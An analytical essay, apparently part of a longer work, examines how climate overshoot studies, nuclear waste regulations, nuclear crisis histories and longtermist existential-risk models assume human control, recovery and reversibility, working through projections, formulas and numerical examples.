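The 1.5°C limit applies to averages over several decades, so one hot year does not breach it. Long-term warming stood at 1.4°C in September 2026, according to Carrier Management (2026). A UNEP report on overshoot published that month said that warming would probably pass 1.5°C within a few years. The Irish Times' *Battle to halt global heating at 1.5 degrees is lost* (2026) reports that the overshoot is expected to last several decades. In UNEP's most optimistic scenario, warming peaks at 1.8°C and could fall to 1.6°C by 2100. Debra Roberts, who co-wrote the report, said that countries' ambition would determine whether the overshoot lasts for decades or millennia.

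UNEP's October report gives slightly more hope of a return below the limit. The table shows its projections, as reported in Mail & Guardian's *UN warns world will exceed 1.5°C global warming target* (2026).

| What governments do | Warming |
|---|---|
| Follow the pathway with the least overshoot | Peak of 1.7–1.8°C around 2050, then about a 50% chance of being back at 1.5°C by 2100 |
| Meet all their pledges and net-zero targets | About 2.1°C |
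| Meet their climate pledges and make similar efforts afterwards | 2.6°C |
| Continue current policies | Up to 2.8°C by 2100, and still rising |

The 50% in the first row is the chance of returning to 1.5°C *if* governments follow the pathway, which requires cutting greenhouse gas emissions by 18% by 2030 and 45% by 2035, compared with 2025. Their latest pledges would cut emissions by only 5–8% and 11–15% by those years. If there were a 20% chance that governments did everything the pathway requires, the chance of returning to 1.5°C by this route would be 10%.

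### Removing the carbon

Warming is roughly proportional to the total carbon dioxide people have emitted. *Overconfidence in climate overshoot* (Schleussner, Ganti and colleagues, 2024) uses a median estimate of 0.45°C for every 1,000 billion tonnes, so 0.1°C corresponds to about 220 billion tonnes, or roughly five years of current emissions. IIASA, a research institute in Austria, similarly reports that reversing 0.1°C of warming would require removing about five years' worth of emissions.

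UNEP's lowest pathway requires removing and permanently storing about 320 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide this century. That alone would reverse only about 0.15°C of warming, so the pathway probably also relies on falling emissions of other gases, such as methane. Methods other than planting trees now remove about 2 million tonnes a year, and at that rate removing 320 billion tonnes would take 160,000 years. The geographer Julia Pongratz said in November 2026 that a year of such removal offsets 30 minutes of the world's fossil emissions (dpa-AFX, *Weltweite CO2-Emissionen steigen*, 2026). Trees cannot make up the difference because, according to PBS, UNEP estimates that planting them could lower global temperature by a tenth of a degree at most.

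Schleussner and colleagues also investigated how far the amount of removal depends on the climate's response. They took a single emissions pathway, in which net carbon dioxide emissions reach zero in 2060, and ran it 2,237 times through FaIR, a simple model of the climate and carbon cycle. Emissions were the same in every run. What varied was how strongly the climate responded to them, within the range that the IPCC considers plausible. For each run that was above 1.5°C in 2060, they calculated how much carbon dioxide people would have to remove, beyond any they still emitted, to be back at 1.5°C in 2100:

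net removal = (T₂₀₆₀ − 1.5) / c

T₂₀₆₀ is the warming in 2060, and c is the cooling per tonne of net removal. The estimate of c comes from running the model again with net removal of 20 billion tonnes a year from 2061. Suppose warming in one run is 1.7°C in 2060, and each 100 billion tonnes removed lowers it by 0.05°C. Returning to 1.5°C then takes 400 billion tonnes of net removal, or 10 billion a year for 40 years.

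The median run needed no net removal because the researchers had chosen a pathway whose median warming peaks close to 1.5°C. But the middle half of the runs needed between zero and 400 billion tonnes, and a quarter needed more. An analyst who reported only the median would have concluded that the pathway required no net removal. The IPCC's labels can mislead in the same way because they describe median warming. The median exceeds the limit by up to about 0.1°C in a "limited overshoot" pathway and by up to 0.3°C in a "high overshoot" pathway, but much higher warming is possible in either.

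The result comes from one pathway and one simple model. Schleussner and colleagues acknowledge that there is little data on how the climate responds to net removal, and that even complex models may miss abrupt changes, such as forests or frozen ground releasing their carbon. The pathway also looks too optimistic now, because JPI Climate's *10 Years after the Paris Agreement* (2026) describes keeping to 1.5°C with little or no overshoot as no longer attainable and puts the lowest median peak at around 1.7°C. After a peak that high, even a typical climate response would require net removal.

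Schleussner and colleagues recommend building the capacity to remove several hundred billion tonnes of carbon dioxide, in case the climate responds more strongly than expected. This is an example of Ashby's requisite variety, because a controller that may face a strong response needs spare capacity to counter it. A government that plans to use all its removal capacity to reach net zero has no reserve, and one that plans for no removal may never develop the technology. Some researchers propose limiting peak warming with solar geoengineering, which would cool the planet by reflecting sunlight, but Schleussner and colleagues warn that this could commit people to centuries of both geoengineering and carbon removal.

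The assumptions about control and reversibility are also connected. Byers, Al Khourdajie and colleagues (2026) point out that lasting damage to ecosystems may reduce their ability to take up carbon. For example, a forest that burns during the overshoot can't absorb carbon to help bring temperatures back down.

### Which harms would follow the temperature down?

Sea level responds so slowly that it will keep rising for centuries even if temperatures fall. Schleussner and colleagues estimate that it will rise about 80 cm by 2300 without any overshoot, plus about 40 cm for each 100 years above 1.5°C. The rise could be about three times as high if ice and oceans respond strongly. The researchers caution that the added rise may be proportional to the time above 1.5°C only for pathways like the ones they studied, in which temperatures fall at similar rates.

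Their work also gives a strong reason to try to reverse the warming, even though doing so would not restore the earlier climate. They compared pathways that hold the temperature at its peak with pathways that lower it by 0.03–0.04°C per decade, roughly the rate expected if net emissions of all greenhouse gases reached zero. The slow decline avoids about 40 cm of sea-level rise by 2300, or about 1.5 metres in a high-risk case, and limits the thawing of frozen ground. At that pace, though, cooling from 1.8°C to 1.5°C would take 75 to 100 years, so a return by 2100 from a peak around 2050 would require much faster cooling.

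Regional climates can also differ at the same global temperature. Schleussner and colleagues compared overshoot with stabilisation in two detailed climate models. The clearest differences were around the North Atlantic, where a system of currents called the Atlantic Meridional Overturning Circulation (AMOC) carries heat towards Europe. In one model, the AMOC recovered only about a century after the peak. The size of the regional differences varied between the models, and neither included the extra meltwater from Greenland that might hinder the AMOC's recovery.

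Slow harms, such as deep-ocean warming, depend on how long an overshoot lasts as well as how high it goes. *The Climate Keeps Receipts* describes a 2026 study by Kirsten Zickfeld, H. Damon Matthews and a colleague, who compared 42 pairs of simulations. In each pair, one simulation overshot and then returned to the temperature of the other before 2100. The lasting changes were proportional to the degree-years of overshoot, which is the excess temperature added up over time. An excess of 0.4°C for 25 years is 10 degree-years, and 0.2°C for 80 years is 16, so the lower but longer overshoot leaves more heat in the ocean.

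The researchers started with nearly 200 simulations and discarded more than half, because many of the overshoots did not return cleanly to the baseline temperature. They needed to do this to isolate the effect of a successful return. Their result therefore describes what remains after the temperature has come down, but does not indicate how likely the temperature is to come down.

A distant fall in temperature is of little use to people deciding now how to protect themselves. A city that designs its drains for a cooler climate in 2100 may flood in 2060, while temperatures are still higher. Schleussner and colleagues estimate that planners would have to look ahead 50 years or more before a possible decline affected their decisions, but the EU's adaptation strategy covers three decades.

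### Tipping points and hysteresis

Some systems don't change in proportion to the warming, because they have tipping points. Sinet, Delmeire and colleagues (2026), in *A Criterion for Safe Overshoot in Coupled Tipping Systems*, use a simple equation for a system of this kind:

dx/dt = 3x − x³ + μ

Here x is the state of the system, and μ is the *forcing*, the outside pressure on it. For example, x could be the amount of ice a region has lost and μ the warming, both on arbitrary scales.

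On a graph with the forcing on the horizontal axis and the state on the vertical axis, the states in which the system can settle form two separate curves. The lower curve runs from the left and stops at a forcing of 2, and the upper curve runs from the right and stops at −2. Between −2 and 2, where both curves exist, a dashed line separates them. A system above the dashed line moves to the upper curve, and a system below it moves to the lower one.

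Suppose the system starts on the lower curve with no forcing, at x = −1.7. As the forcing rises to 2, x rises gradually to −1. Just beyond 2 the lower curve ends, and x jumps to about 2. If the forcing then returns to zero, x falls only to 1.7, because the upper curve still exists there. The forcing has to drop to −2 before the system falls back to the lower curve. This dependence on the past is called hysteresis. Greenland's ice sheet is an example. If a system tips at 1.7°C of warming, a return to 1.5°C may not reverse the change.

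### Crossing a threshold briefly

Ritchie, Bastiaansen and colleagues (2026) note in *The role of coupling and timescales for interacting tipping elements* that tipping takes years for coral reefs and millennia for large ice sheets. If the forcing drops back before the system's own state has crossed the boundary beyond which it tips, the system returns to its original state. A 50-year overshoot might therefore be brief for an ice sheet but far too long for a reef.

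The time available to prevent tipping depends on how far the forcing exceeds the threshold. In the equation above, the system moves most slowly near x = −1, where its speed is about M + 3(x + 1)² and M is the excess forcing. The time it takes to pass through this region is roughly proportional to 1/√M. If the forcing jumps from 0 to 2.01, it has to return to 0 within about 17 units of time to prevent tipping. If it jumps to 2.04, four times as far above the threshold, it has to return within about 8.

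For an overshoot that rises and falls smoothly, Sinet and colleagues give the approximate rule from earlier research. The overshoot is safe if

σMD² < 16

where M is now the peak height above the threshold, D is the time spent above it, and σ is a constant that depends on the system. The tolerable peak falls with the square of the duration. Suppose a system can just survive a peak of 0.4°C above its threshold if the overshoot lasts 50 years. If it lasts 100 years, the highest safe peak is only 0.1°C. The rule is reliable only for small, slow overshoots, so one should not use it to conclude that the system could survive 1.6°C for 25 years.

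Duration therefore matters even more for tipping than for gradual harms. Halving an overshoot's height and doubling its duration leaves its degree-years unchanged but doubles MD².

People can sometimes cross a threshold without tipping a system, but the rule is hard to apply to the real climate. M and D are measured from the system's own threshold, which may be above or below 1.5°C, and both the threshold and σ are uncertain for ice sheets and ocean currents. The rule also assumes that the forcing comes back down, so an overshoot within the rule's limits is safe only if carbon removal and emissions cuts succeed.

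One tipping system can also push another. Meltwater from Greenland, for example, can weaken the AMOC. Sinet and colleagues derived a criterion for cases in which a slow system affects a fast one. To a first approximation, the fast system survives if

F × H / √K < 1

H is how far the slow system's push, at its peak, exceeds the fast system's threshold. K measures how sharply the push rises and falls around that peak, so a small K means a long push. F is how sensitive the fast system is. If the push follows a parabola, its duration D satisfies D² = 8H/K, and the criterion becomes another limit on height times duration squared.

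Whether a slower upstream change is safer depends on what determines the strength of its push on the faster downstream system. If the strength depends on the slow system's state, a tenfold slowdown makes the push last longer, and the fast system can tolerate only a tenth as much excess over its threshold. If it depends on how fast the slow system is changing, as it does with meltwater from an ice sheet, the slowdown also makes the push ten times weaker, and it may never reach the threshold. The permanent loss of an ice sheet therefore need not shut down the ocean currents that its meltwater disturbs. Sinet and colleagues assume that influence runs in only one direction and use highly simplified models, so their result does not show that the real AMOC is safe.

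### Does the economy recover?

In *Temporary Warming, Lasting Losses*, Schongart, Schwarz and colleagues (2025) estimate that a temporary overshoot of about 0.2°C may make losses of global GDP 14% to 31% higher than they would be without it. For example, a loss of 10% of GDP would become 11.4% to 13.1%. The damage may last through this century even if temperatures start to fall before 2100. Under current policies, each additional 0.1°C of warming by 2030 commits the world to losing a further 1.7 to 12 percentage points of GDP by the end of the century.

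That range is wide partly because economists disagree about whether heat reduces income only while it lasts or does permanent damage. Suppose an economy normally grows by 2% a year, but an overshoot cuts this to 1.5% for 20 years. If growth then returns to 2%, the loss is permanent, and the economy remains about 9% smaller than it would have been, however much the climate cools. To recover the loss, the economy would have to grow faster than 2% for a while.

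Estimates of economic damage depend heavily on whether warming is assumed to affect growth permanently or temporarily. *Economic Impacts of Climate Change in the United States* (2025) compares published estimates by running them through the same model with the same temperatures. Estimates in which warming permanently affects growth imply that US GDP will be more than 15% lower by 2100 than without climate change. Estimates with only temporary effects on growth imply a loss of a few percent at most, and those with partial persistence fall in between.

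Schongart and colleagues' conclusion also covers only this century. If the temperature returns to 1.5°C only around 2100, the economy has almost no time to recover before the analysis ends. Their results are good evidence against assuming that income will recover as soon as the temperature does, but weaker evidence that it never will.

A global total also hides differences in who can recover. In the most severe cases that Schongart and colleagues considered, with high sensitivity to warming and persistent damage to growth, more than 30% of countries risk becoming poorer per person in absolute terms this century. Byers and colleagues argue that the same overshoot may be manageable for a society with the means to adapt but cause permanent loss in a vulnerable one. Some losses, such as a farmer's death in a 2060 heatwave, are permanent in any society, even though cooler summers in 2100 may help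 the farmer's grandchildren.

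## How much human control do nuclear risk analyses assume?

Some radioactive waste will stay dangerous for longer than any government has lasted. American regulations therefore limit how long a safety assessment may assume that somebody is guarding it. Analysts of nuclear war face a similar question about the people who command the weapons, but often take the answer for granted.

### The 100-year rule

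Active institutional controls are actions that keep a waste site safe, such as guarding, monitoring and repairing it. For deep repositories, the Code of Federal Regulations' *Assurance requirements* call for operators to maintain these controls for as long as practicable, but bar safety assessments from relying on them for more than 100 years after disposal. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Licensing Requirements for Land Disposal of Radioactive Waste* (1982) set a similar limit for low-level waste near the surface, where the 100 years start when the operator transfers the site to the state or federal government that owns the land. Both limits were in force in the summer of 2026.

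In an appendix to the repository rules, the Code of Federal Regulations commits the federal government to keeping ownership of the sites, but requires officials to assume that no active control prevents or reduces a release after the first 100 years. The limit is therefore not a forecast that the guards will leave. When the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses civilian nuclear sites, issued its low-level waste rules, it described the period of reliable government control as one of the assumptions that relied more on judgment.

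This assumption affects how operators bury the waste. Most low-level waste will decay to an acceptable hazard within 100 years, so it needs no special protection against intruders. More dangerous "Class C" waste has to lie at least five metres down, or under barriers that should keep people out for 500 years. Caesium-137, for example, has a half-life of about 30 years, so about 10% of it remains after 100 years but only about 0.001% after 500. If regulators had trusted governments to guard the sites for 500 years, they could have allowed much of the Class C waste in ordinary trenches.

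Warning markers and archives are passive controls because they can work when nobody is on duty. The Code of Federal Regulations section *Passive institutional controls* lets the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) credit them with reducing the likelihood of intrusion for several hundred years at most, and never with eliminating it entirely.

In July 2026 the NRC proposed a major revision of its low-level waste rules. An earlier draft, *Integrated Low-Level Radioactive Waste Disposal*, kept the 100-year limit and specified that it applies to technical analyses, so a regulator can still require guards for longer. The draft also set assessment periods of 1,000 or 10,000 years, depending on the waste. The existing rules set no period for assessing releases to the public. One state has required a 500-year assessment, while another has required operators to assess releases up to the time of the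 peak dose, which in practice meant a million years.

The July proposal would require applicants to demonstrate that an inadvertent intruder "will not" receive more than 5 millisieverts a year, about twice the average natural dose. The American Nuclear Society (2026), a professional body, objected that nobody can demonstrate this, because the calculation depends on stylized scenarios about what people will do in the distant future. It suggested instead requiring a projection of doses "consistent with certain assumptions". This request is reasonable because, without such wording, readers may mistake an assumption about future behaviour for a finding.

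### Planning for controls to fail

Even a century of reliable control may be too much to assume. In 1953 the Hooker Chemical company sold a chemical dump at Love Canal, in Niagara Falls, New York, to the local school board for one dollar. The deed's warning about the buried chemicals stayed in the records, but it didn't stop the board from building a school there or developers from putting up houses nearby. By 1978 the state was moving families out.

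A committee of the US National Research Council studied contaminated nuclear weapons sites in *Long-Term Institutional Management of U.S. Department of Energy Legacy Waste Sites* (2000). The Department of Energy expected that 109 of 144 sites would never be clean enough for unrestricted use. The committee advised planners to assume that many of the barriers and stewardship measures will eventually fail, and that much of what scientists believe about the waste's behaviour may turn out to be wrong. It recommended that planners combine removing contamination, isolating what remains and looking after the site, and that they revisit their decisions as knowledge improves.

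The 100-year rule lets an assessment treat control as perfect for a century and then absent, but the committee's advice implies a different picture. Suppose controls have a 1% chance of failing permanently each year. They would still last 100 years on average, but there would be a 63% chance of failure within the first century, when short-lived waste is most dangerous. The rule overestimates control during that century and underestimates it afterwards. It is still useful because it is easy to check and stops applicants from relying on guards to keep a site safe for 10,000 years.

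### Drilling into the repository by accident

The Waste Isolation Pilot Plant (WIPP) is a repository in a salt bed in New Mexico for waste from nuclear weapons production. Its safety assessment covers 10,000 years. According to Sandia National Laboratories (2024), which carries out the calculations, nothing escapes to the accessible environment if people leave the repository alone. Only people who drill into it by accident could cause a release, so the estimated risk depends on what the analysts assume about drillers.

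WIPP lies in the Delaware Basin, a busy oil and gas region. Analysts have to count the deep holes drilled there in the previous 100 years and assume the same rate will continue. The DOE (1999) counted wells for oil, gas, potash and sulphur that went below 2,150 feet, the depth of the repository, and left out holes drilled to investigate the WIPP site. The DOE's first application, in 1996, used a rate of 46.8 boreholes per square kilometre per 10,000 years. By its 2019 application, after a drilling boom, the rate had risen to 99.

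A computer then generates random futures in which boreholes strike the waste at different times and places. The drill can bring waste up directly, and gas pressure can force out loose solids or contaminated brine. Later, water may rise through the abandoned hole into the Culebra, a water-bearing layer of rock above the repository. The analysts run 10,000 futures for each of 100 sets of uncertain values, such as how easily plutonium dissolves. They use the results to plot the probability that the total release exceeds any given amount. That probability must be below one in ten for the regulatory limit and below one in a thousand for ten times the limit.

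The table gives the average number of boreholes that would hit waste covering a tenth of a square kilometre over 10,000 years, assuming guards prevent all drilling for the period in the first column.

| Years of perfect control | Hits at the 1996 rate | Hits at the 2019 rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.7 | 9.9 |
| 100 | 4.6 | 9.8 |
| 1,000 | 4.2 | 8.9 |
| 10,000 | 0 | 0 |

Guarding the site for another 900 years prevents only about a tenth of the hits, though these are the earliest ones, which would reach the most radioactive waste. The change in the drilling rate between the two applications matters much more. Assuming permanent control would remove the risk from the analysis entirely, but the 100-year rule forbids this assumption.

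More hits do not necessarily push releases over the limits. *Analysis Report for a 12-Panel PA Sensitivity Study* (2025) added two panels, or groups of storage rooms, to the ten in the original layout. Releases through the Culebra rose slightly at low probabilities, and some other releases fell slightly. The average total release stayed below the limits. The EPA has since approved replacement panels to restore lost capacity.

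The rules require analysts to assume that people will drill for oil at today's rate for 10,000 years. Nobody expects this, but the wells stand in for intrusions that nobody can predict. Analysts must also assume that drilling methods stay the same, and leave out people who dig up the waste on purpose. Future drillers might do more damage than analysts assume, or they might detect the waste before reaching it. Because the assumptions are explicit, a critic can double the rate or change the drilling method and see whether WIPP still passes.

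### Getting the waste back out

If a nuclear waste repository turns out to be a mistake, people might want to take the waste out again. In *Reversibility and Retrievability* (2011), the OECD's Nuclear Energy Agency defines reversibility as the ability in principle to reverse decisions made while a repository is being developed. It defines retrievability as the ability in principle to recover waste after it has been put in place.

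Keeping waste retrievable relies on the kind of continuing human control that deep disposal is meant to make unnecessary. Retrieval is easiest while the tunnels are open, but open tunnels need ventilation, pumping and guards. They also keep workers near the waste for longer, can let water in, and make theft easier. Once the repository is sealed, rock and clay isolate the waste without people having to maintain or guard it. At WIPP, the salt slowly creeps inward and closes around the waste, which isolates it well but makes it hard to recover.

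Suppose operators keep a repository open for a century in case they find a defect, and each year there is a 0.1% chance that war or bankruptcy makes them abandon it unsealed. The chance of abandonment over the century is then about 9.5%. Assuming abandonment would do as much harm as an undetected defect and nothing else differs, keeping the repository open is worthwhile only if the operators have more than a 9.5% chance of finding and repairing a defect that they could not have repaired after sealing. A government can improve this tradeoff by sealing filled sections early and keeping only the empty ones open.

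Bergen argues on moral grounds that people should be able to stop nuclear technologies and undo the harm they cause. People develop technologies partly to meet their responsibilities to others, but every technology falls short of those responsibilities in some way, so people need to be able to change course. Since nobody can foresee all the effects of nuclear energy before using it, Bergen proposes treating its introduction as an experiment on society that people should be able to end.

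Bergen wants people to be able to undo institutional outcomes as well as waste. Nuclear programmes tend to bring secrecy and centralized authority, and digging up canisters would not remove either. Bergen also examines how US policy on geological disposal risked lock-in, where a technology or institution persists because it has become very hard to change. Bergen treats reversibility as a matter of degree that depends on the technology and its setting, whereas a strict standard might rule out nearly everything, including leaving existing waste where it is. The argument therefore works best for comparing designs. If two repositories are about equally safe, it gives a reason to prefer the one that is easier to stop or repair.

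### Crisis management or luck?

Assessors of waste sites have to assume that human control will end, whereas accounts of nuclear crises often assume that it worked. In *The Unbearable Lightness of Luck* (2017), the political scientist Benoît Pelopidas argues that scholars are overconfident about how manageable these crises are. During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, the United States and the Soviet Union came close to war over Soviet missiles in Cuba. Because the crisis ended peacefully, many writers treat it as a model of good crisis management and look for the decisions that produced the peace. Pelopidas considers an escape lucky if it did not depend on efforts at control, or if it happened because control failed, for instance if someone prevented a launch by disobeying a commander's order.

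Secrecy makes this overconfidence worse. A Soviet general first revealed to American participants in 1992 that Soviet forces in Cuba had held short-range nuclear weapons during the crisis. Until then, American analyses of a possible invasion had left out one of its most dangerous outcomes. Robert McNamara, the US defence secretary during the crisis, later said that luck had prevented nuclear war. His opinion is informed by first-hand knowledge of the decisions, but it is not proof, because he could not observe what would have happened without that luck.

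Scott Sagan's *The Limits of Safety* (1993) gives more direct evidence, using accidents and false alarms in the US nuclear command to compare two theories. According to "high reliability" theory, organisations can run dangerous systems safely if their leaders put safety first, build in backups and learn from mistakes. According to "normal accidents" theory, serious accidents will eventually happen in systems whose parts interact in complicated ways and that leave little time to correct errors. Sagan found more support for the second theory, partly because military organisations had reasons to hide their mistakes, which made it harder to learn from them.

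Backups could also create new dangers. The US Air Force kept a bomber armed with nuclear weapons flying near its early-warning radar at Thule, in Greenland, so the crew could check whether the base still existed if contact failed. In January 1968 one of these bombers caught fire and crashed a few miles from the base. The conventional explosives in its bombs went off but didn't cause a nuclear explosion, which could have destroyed the radar and looked like the start of a Soviet attack.

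### The bear at Duluth

Sagan documents a smaller incident from the Cuban crisis that shows how hard it is to judge a near miss. Late on 25 October 1962, a guard at a military centre in Duluth, Minnesota, mistook a bear climbing the fence for an intruder, shot at it and set off the sabotage alarm. The alarm was connected to other bases in the region. At Volk Field in Wisconsin, faulty wiring set off the wrong signal, the one for nuclear-armed fighter aircraft to take off. The pilots knew there would be no drills during the crisis, so they believed that war had begun. Officers contacted Duluth and learned of the mistake, and one of them drove onto the runway, flashing the car's lights to stop the aircraft.

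Human control was part of what kept the aircraft on the ground. The officers checked the alarm with its source, and the communication link worked. But there was no planned way to recall the aircraft at that point, so somebody had to improvise with a car. If the call had taken a little longer, the officers' good decision could have come too late to stop the aircraft.

Even if the aircraft had taken off, much more would have had to go wrong to start a nuclear war. Their weapons were for shooting down Soviet bombers, and there were none to shoot down. The more realistic dangers were a crash or a pilot mistaking an American bomber for an enemy. Calling the incident a near miss for nuclear war leaves out those further failures and credits the car with preventing everything that might have followed.

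Suppose, using invented figures, that there was a 50% chance the car would arrive too late, a 2% chance that a pilot would then fire at something, and a 10% chance that this would lead to war. The incident would then have carried a 0.1% risk of war, and 50 independent incidents like it would carry a combined risk of about 5%. In a long-horizon analysis, the number of such incidents can matter as much as how close any one of them came to war.

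### Safeguards and deterrence

Critics of the luck argument reply that leaders avoided nuclear war because they understood what it would do to them. Kenneth Waltz made this case in *The Spread of Nuclear Weapons* (1995), a debate with Sagan. He argued that even a modest chance of nuclear retaliation makes leaders cautious, so deterrence can work without perfect organisations.

The Cuban crisis offers some support. On 27 October, Soviet officers in Cuba shot down an American U-2 spy plane. Kennedy's advisers had agreed earlier to bomb the responsible missile site if this happened, but Kennedy held back, and Khrushchev agreed the next day to withdraw the nuclear missiles. Both leaders deliberately avoided war. Kennedy controlled the American response, but the Soviet officers had fired without Moscow's permission, so Khrushchev did not fully control his forces.

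Deterrence explains little about accidents, in which nobody has decided to attack, so the reply relies on technical safeguards for those. In January 1961 an American bomber broke up over Goldsboro, North Carolina, and dropped two hydrogen bombs. One of them went through most of the steps needed to explode, but a safety switch stopped it. The accident can support optimism, because the safeguard worked, or pessimism, because it was the last one left and an engineer who reviewed the accident in 1969 thought the design was not safe enough.

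Optimists can make a better argument from the longer record. The Pentagon has acknowledged 32 serious accidents with nuclear weapons between 1950 and 1980, nearly all of them before 1969. None caused a nuclear explosion. After the Thule crash, the United States stopped keeping armed bombers in the air, which removed a common source of accidents. This suggests that people can learn from accidents and reduce the risk, although it took several crashes to change the policy.

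### Telling luck from control

Six decades without nuclear war since the Cuban crisis are weak evidence for either explanation, partly because a large enough war might have left nobody to study it. Records of what stopped each error would be more informative. Suppose four independent safeguards each stop 90% of the errors that reach them. Out of 1,000 dangerous errors, about 100 would get past the first safeguard, 10 past the second and one past the third. If historians found that 20 had reached the fourth, whether it stopped them or they ended harmlessly by chance, then the safeguards would be weaker than their designers thought, or a common cause would be defeating several at once.

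Such a count needs complete logs. Memoirs and histories record the dramatic cases and leave out alarms that technicians quickly dismissed, so a list of famous near misses makes the system look more dangerous than it was. Secrecy has the opposite effect because it hides incidents. Most nuclear-armed states still keep their archives largely closed, so most of the evidence is about American incidents.

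Exercises could help show how much the outcome of a false alarm depends on the individuals on duty. In November 1979, somebody at the US warning centre loaded test data into the live system by mistake, and screens showed a large Soviet missile attack. Officers checked the satellites and radars directly, found no missiles and called off the alert. If 99 out of 100 other crews made the same checks in a realistic version of this alarm, without knowing it was a test, the 1979 outcome would look like the result of control. If only 60 did, it would look much more like luck. Exercises are less informative about a real crisis, when officers are frightened and already expect an attack.

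Until such evidence exists, analysts of nuclear war could borrow the principle of the 100-year rule and limit how much human control they assume. They might count only safeguards that were designed and tested in advance, not improvised ones. At Volk Field, they could count the call to Duluth but not the car. With the invented figures above, this would double the incident's estimated risk of war from 0.1% to 0.2%. An analyst who thinks this is too strict would have to explain why similar improvisation could be relied on in a future incident.

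## What do studies of humanity's long-run future assume about recovery and permanence?

American regulators rely on guards to protect a waste site for no more than 100 years, but some arguments about humanity's long-run future depend on people keeping the whole world safe for thousands of centuries. These arguments come mostly from longtermists, who hold, roughly, that the best thing people can do today is whatever most benefits the far future. Longtermists consider it enormously important to prevent an existential catastrophe, because it would rule out all the lives that might have followed. The philosopher David Thorstad has shown that preventing such a catastrophe can matter less when the danger is greater.

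### Why a higher risk need not make prevention more valuable

Thorstad (2022), in *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils*, extended a model by Toby Ord and Thomas Adamczewski. Thorstad (2023), in *High risk, low reward*, gives the full proofs. Each century of human existence has the same value, v, and in each century humanity has the same chance, r, of going extinct. A century counts only if humanity survives it and all the earlier ones, so the expected value of the future is

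V = v[(1 − r) + (1 − r)² + (1 − r)³ + …] = v(1 − r)/r

If S is the sum in square brackets, multiplying it by (1 − r) removes its first term, 1 − r. So S − (1 − r)S = 1 − r, which gives S = (1 − r)/r. The future is therefore worth four centuries like this one if the risk is 20% a century, and 999 if it is 0.1%.

If somebody cuts this century's risk by a fraction f, from r to (1 − f)r, and leaves later risks unchanged, the chance of surviving this century rises by fr. Surviving it is worth v for the century and v(1 − r)/r for everything afterwards, a total of v/r. The gain is therefore fr × v/r = fv, and r cancels out. The table shows the effect of halving this century's risk.

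| Risk per century | Rise in the chance of surviving this one | Value of surviving it | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 10 percentage points | 5v | 0.5v |
| 2% | 1 percentage point | 50v | 0.5v |
| 0.2% | 0.1 percentage points | 500v | 0.5v |

When the risk is higher, there is more of it to prevent, but prevention also saves less of the future because later centuries are less likely to happen. Even removing this century's risk entirely adds only v, the value of one century. That is a lot, but an action that cuts the risk by a trillionth adds only a trillionth of that value, and lifting several people out of poverty might do more good.

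Comparing equal fractional cuts favors those who think the risk is high, because a cut of a fixed number of percentage points is worth less when the risk is higher. Lowering the risk by 0.1 percentage points is worth 0.5v when the risk is 0.2% but only 0.005v when it is 20%. Thorstad also considers the case where later centuries are worth more than this one. If their value grows with the square of time, a 10% cut in this century's risk is worth about 50,000v at a risk of 0.2% and 4.5v at 20%. Cutting the risk by 10% in every future century would take extraordinary control over the distant future, yet if all centuries are equally valuable, it is worth only five-ninths of v at a 20% risk.

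Some estimates of the value of prevention are far larger because they assume that it reduces the total risk across all future centuries. Thorstad (2023) counts this as an error in *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*. If existential risk remains at 20% per century, humanity has practically no chance of lasting a million years, whatever anyone does in the first century.

*The Paradox of Doom* (Growiec and Prettner, 2025) presents an economic model in which a higher risk of extinction makes people more impatient, which reduces their incentive to invest in avoiding extinction.

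### The time of perils

Longtermists can avoid Thorstad's conclusion if the risk is high now but will soon become very low and stay there. The astronomer Carl Sagan called the dangerous period the time of perils. Ord makes the case in *The Precipice*, a Future of Life Institute interview. Humanity has survived for about 2,000 centuries, so natural risks are probably below 1 in 1,000 per century. Nuclear weapons raised the danger well above that level, and Ord thinks it has grown since.

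Ord calls the safe condition that might follow "existential security". *What is existential security* quotes the definition as a place where existential risk "is low and stays low". Humanity would eventually succumb to any constant risk, however small, so indefinite security requires the risk to keep falling. If the risk were 10% this century and halved every century after that, humanity would have an 81% chance of never suffering an existential catastrophe.

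In Thorstad's version, the perils last N centuries at risk r, and the risk per century then drops to s. Cutting this century's risk by the fraction f is worth

fv[1 − (1 − r)ᴺ] + fr(1 − r)ᴺ⁻¹ × v(1 − s)/s

The part before the plus sign is always less than v. The part after it is the extra chance of reaching safety, multiplied by the value of a safe future. With a 20% risk during the perils, a 10% cut in this century's risk has the following value.

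| Later risk per century | Perils last 2 centuries | 10 centuries | 50 centuries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.6v | 0.4v | 0.1v |
| 0.1% | 16v | 2.8v | 0.1v |
| 0.01% | 160v | 27v | 0.1v |

The large values depend on a short period of peril followed by a very long period of safety. At a risk of 0.1% a century, the safe period would last 100,000 years on average. The formula also assumes that the safeguards never fail. If there were a 1% chance each century that they broke down and the risk returned to 20% for good, the 16v in the table would fall to about 1.5v.

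Sagan and Ord expect safety to come from greater wisdom. Thorstad replies that they say little about how humanity would become wiser, and examines greater unity as one example. China and India each have more than 15% of the world's people, so a united world would have less than seven times as many people to protect as either country. For a country with 5% of the world's people, the increase would be twentyfold. Thorstad thinks that even if prevention became twenty times as important to those in charge, the increase would be far too small. But this argument limits only how much more the people in charge of a united world would care about the risk. A united world might also be safer because it would have no rivals to race against.

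Leopold Aschenbrenner argued in 2020 that as people get richer, extra consumption matters less to them and they have more to lose, so they should spend more on safety. In his economic model, the risk is proportional to C^ε/H^β, where C is consumption, H is the output of safety work, and ε and β are positive constants. If H grows fast enough, the risk approaches zero. Thorstad considers this one of the best arguments for a time of perils, but objects that the gravest risks come from new technology, not from consumption. Safety technology can be dangerous too, since a system for deflecting asteroids away from the Earth could also send one towards it. The model also assumes that societies spend the optimal amount on safety, although each country would prefer to leave the cost to others.

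Settling other planets would protect humanity mainly against natural disasters. Ord puts the risk of an existential catastrophe from natural causes at about 1 in 10,000 over the next century, compared with 1 in 6 from all causes. A settlement on Mars would give little protection from an engineered disease that travellers could carry there.

Thorstad leaves aside the possibility that AI ends the perils, for example by helping a single authority manage every risk. The omission is important because such an authority might lower the risk quickly and keep it low, but would also be very hard to remove if it governed badly.

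Defenders of the time of perils hypothesis can also reply that they don't need to be sure of it. Someone who gives a 10% chance to the most favourable case in the table, worth 160v, should value the same action at about 16v or more. That is reasonable, but it makes the value of prevention proportional to the chance of a particular kind of lasting control. An analyst who relies on this reply should say what that chance is and why.

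### Would survivors rebuild?

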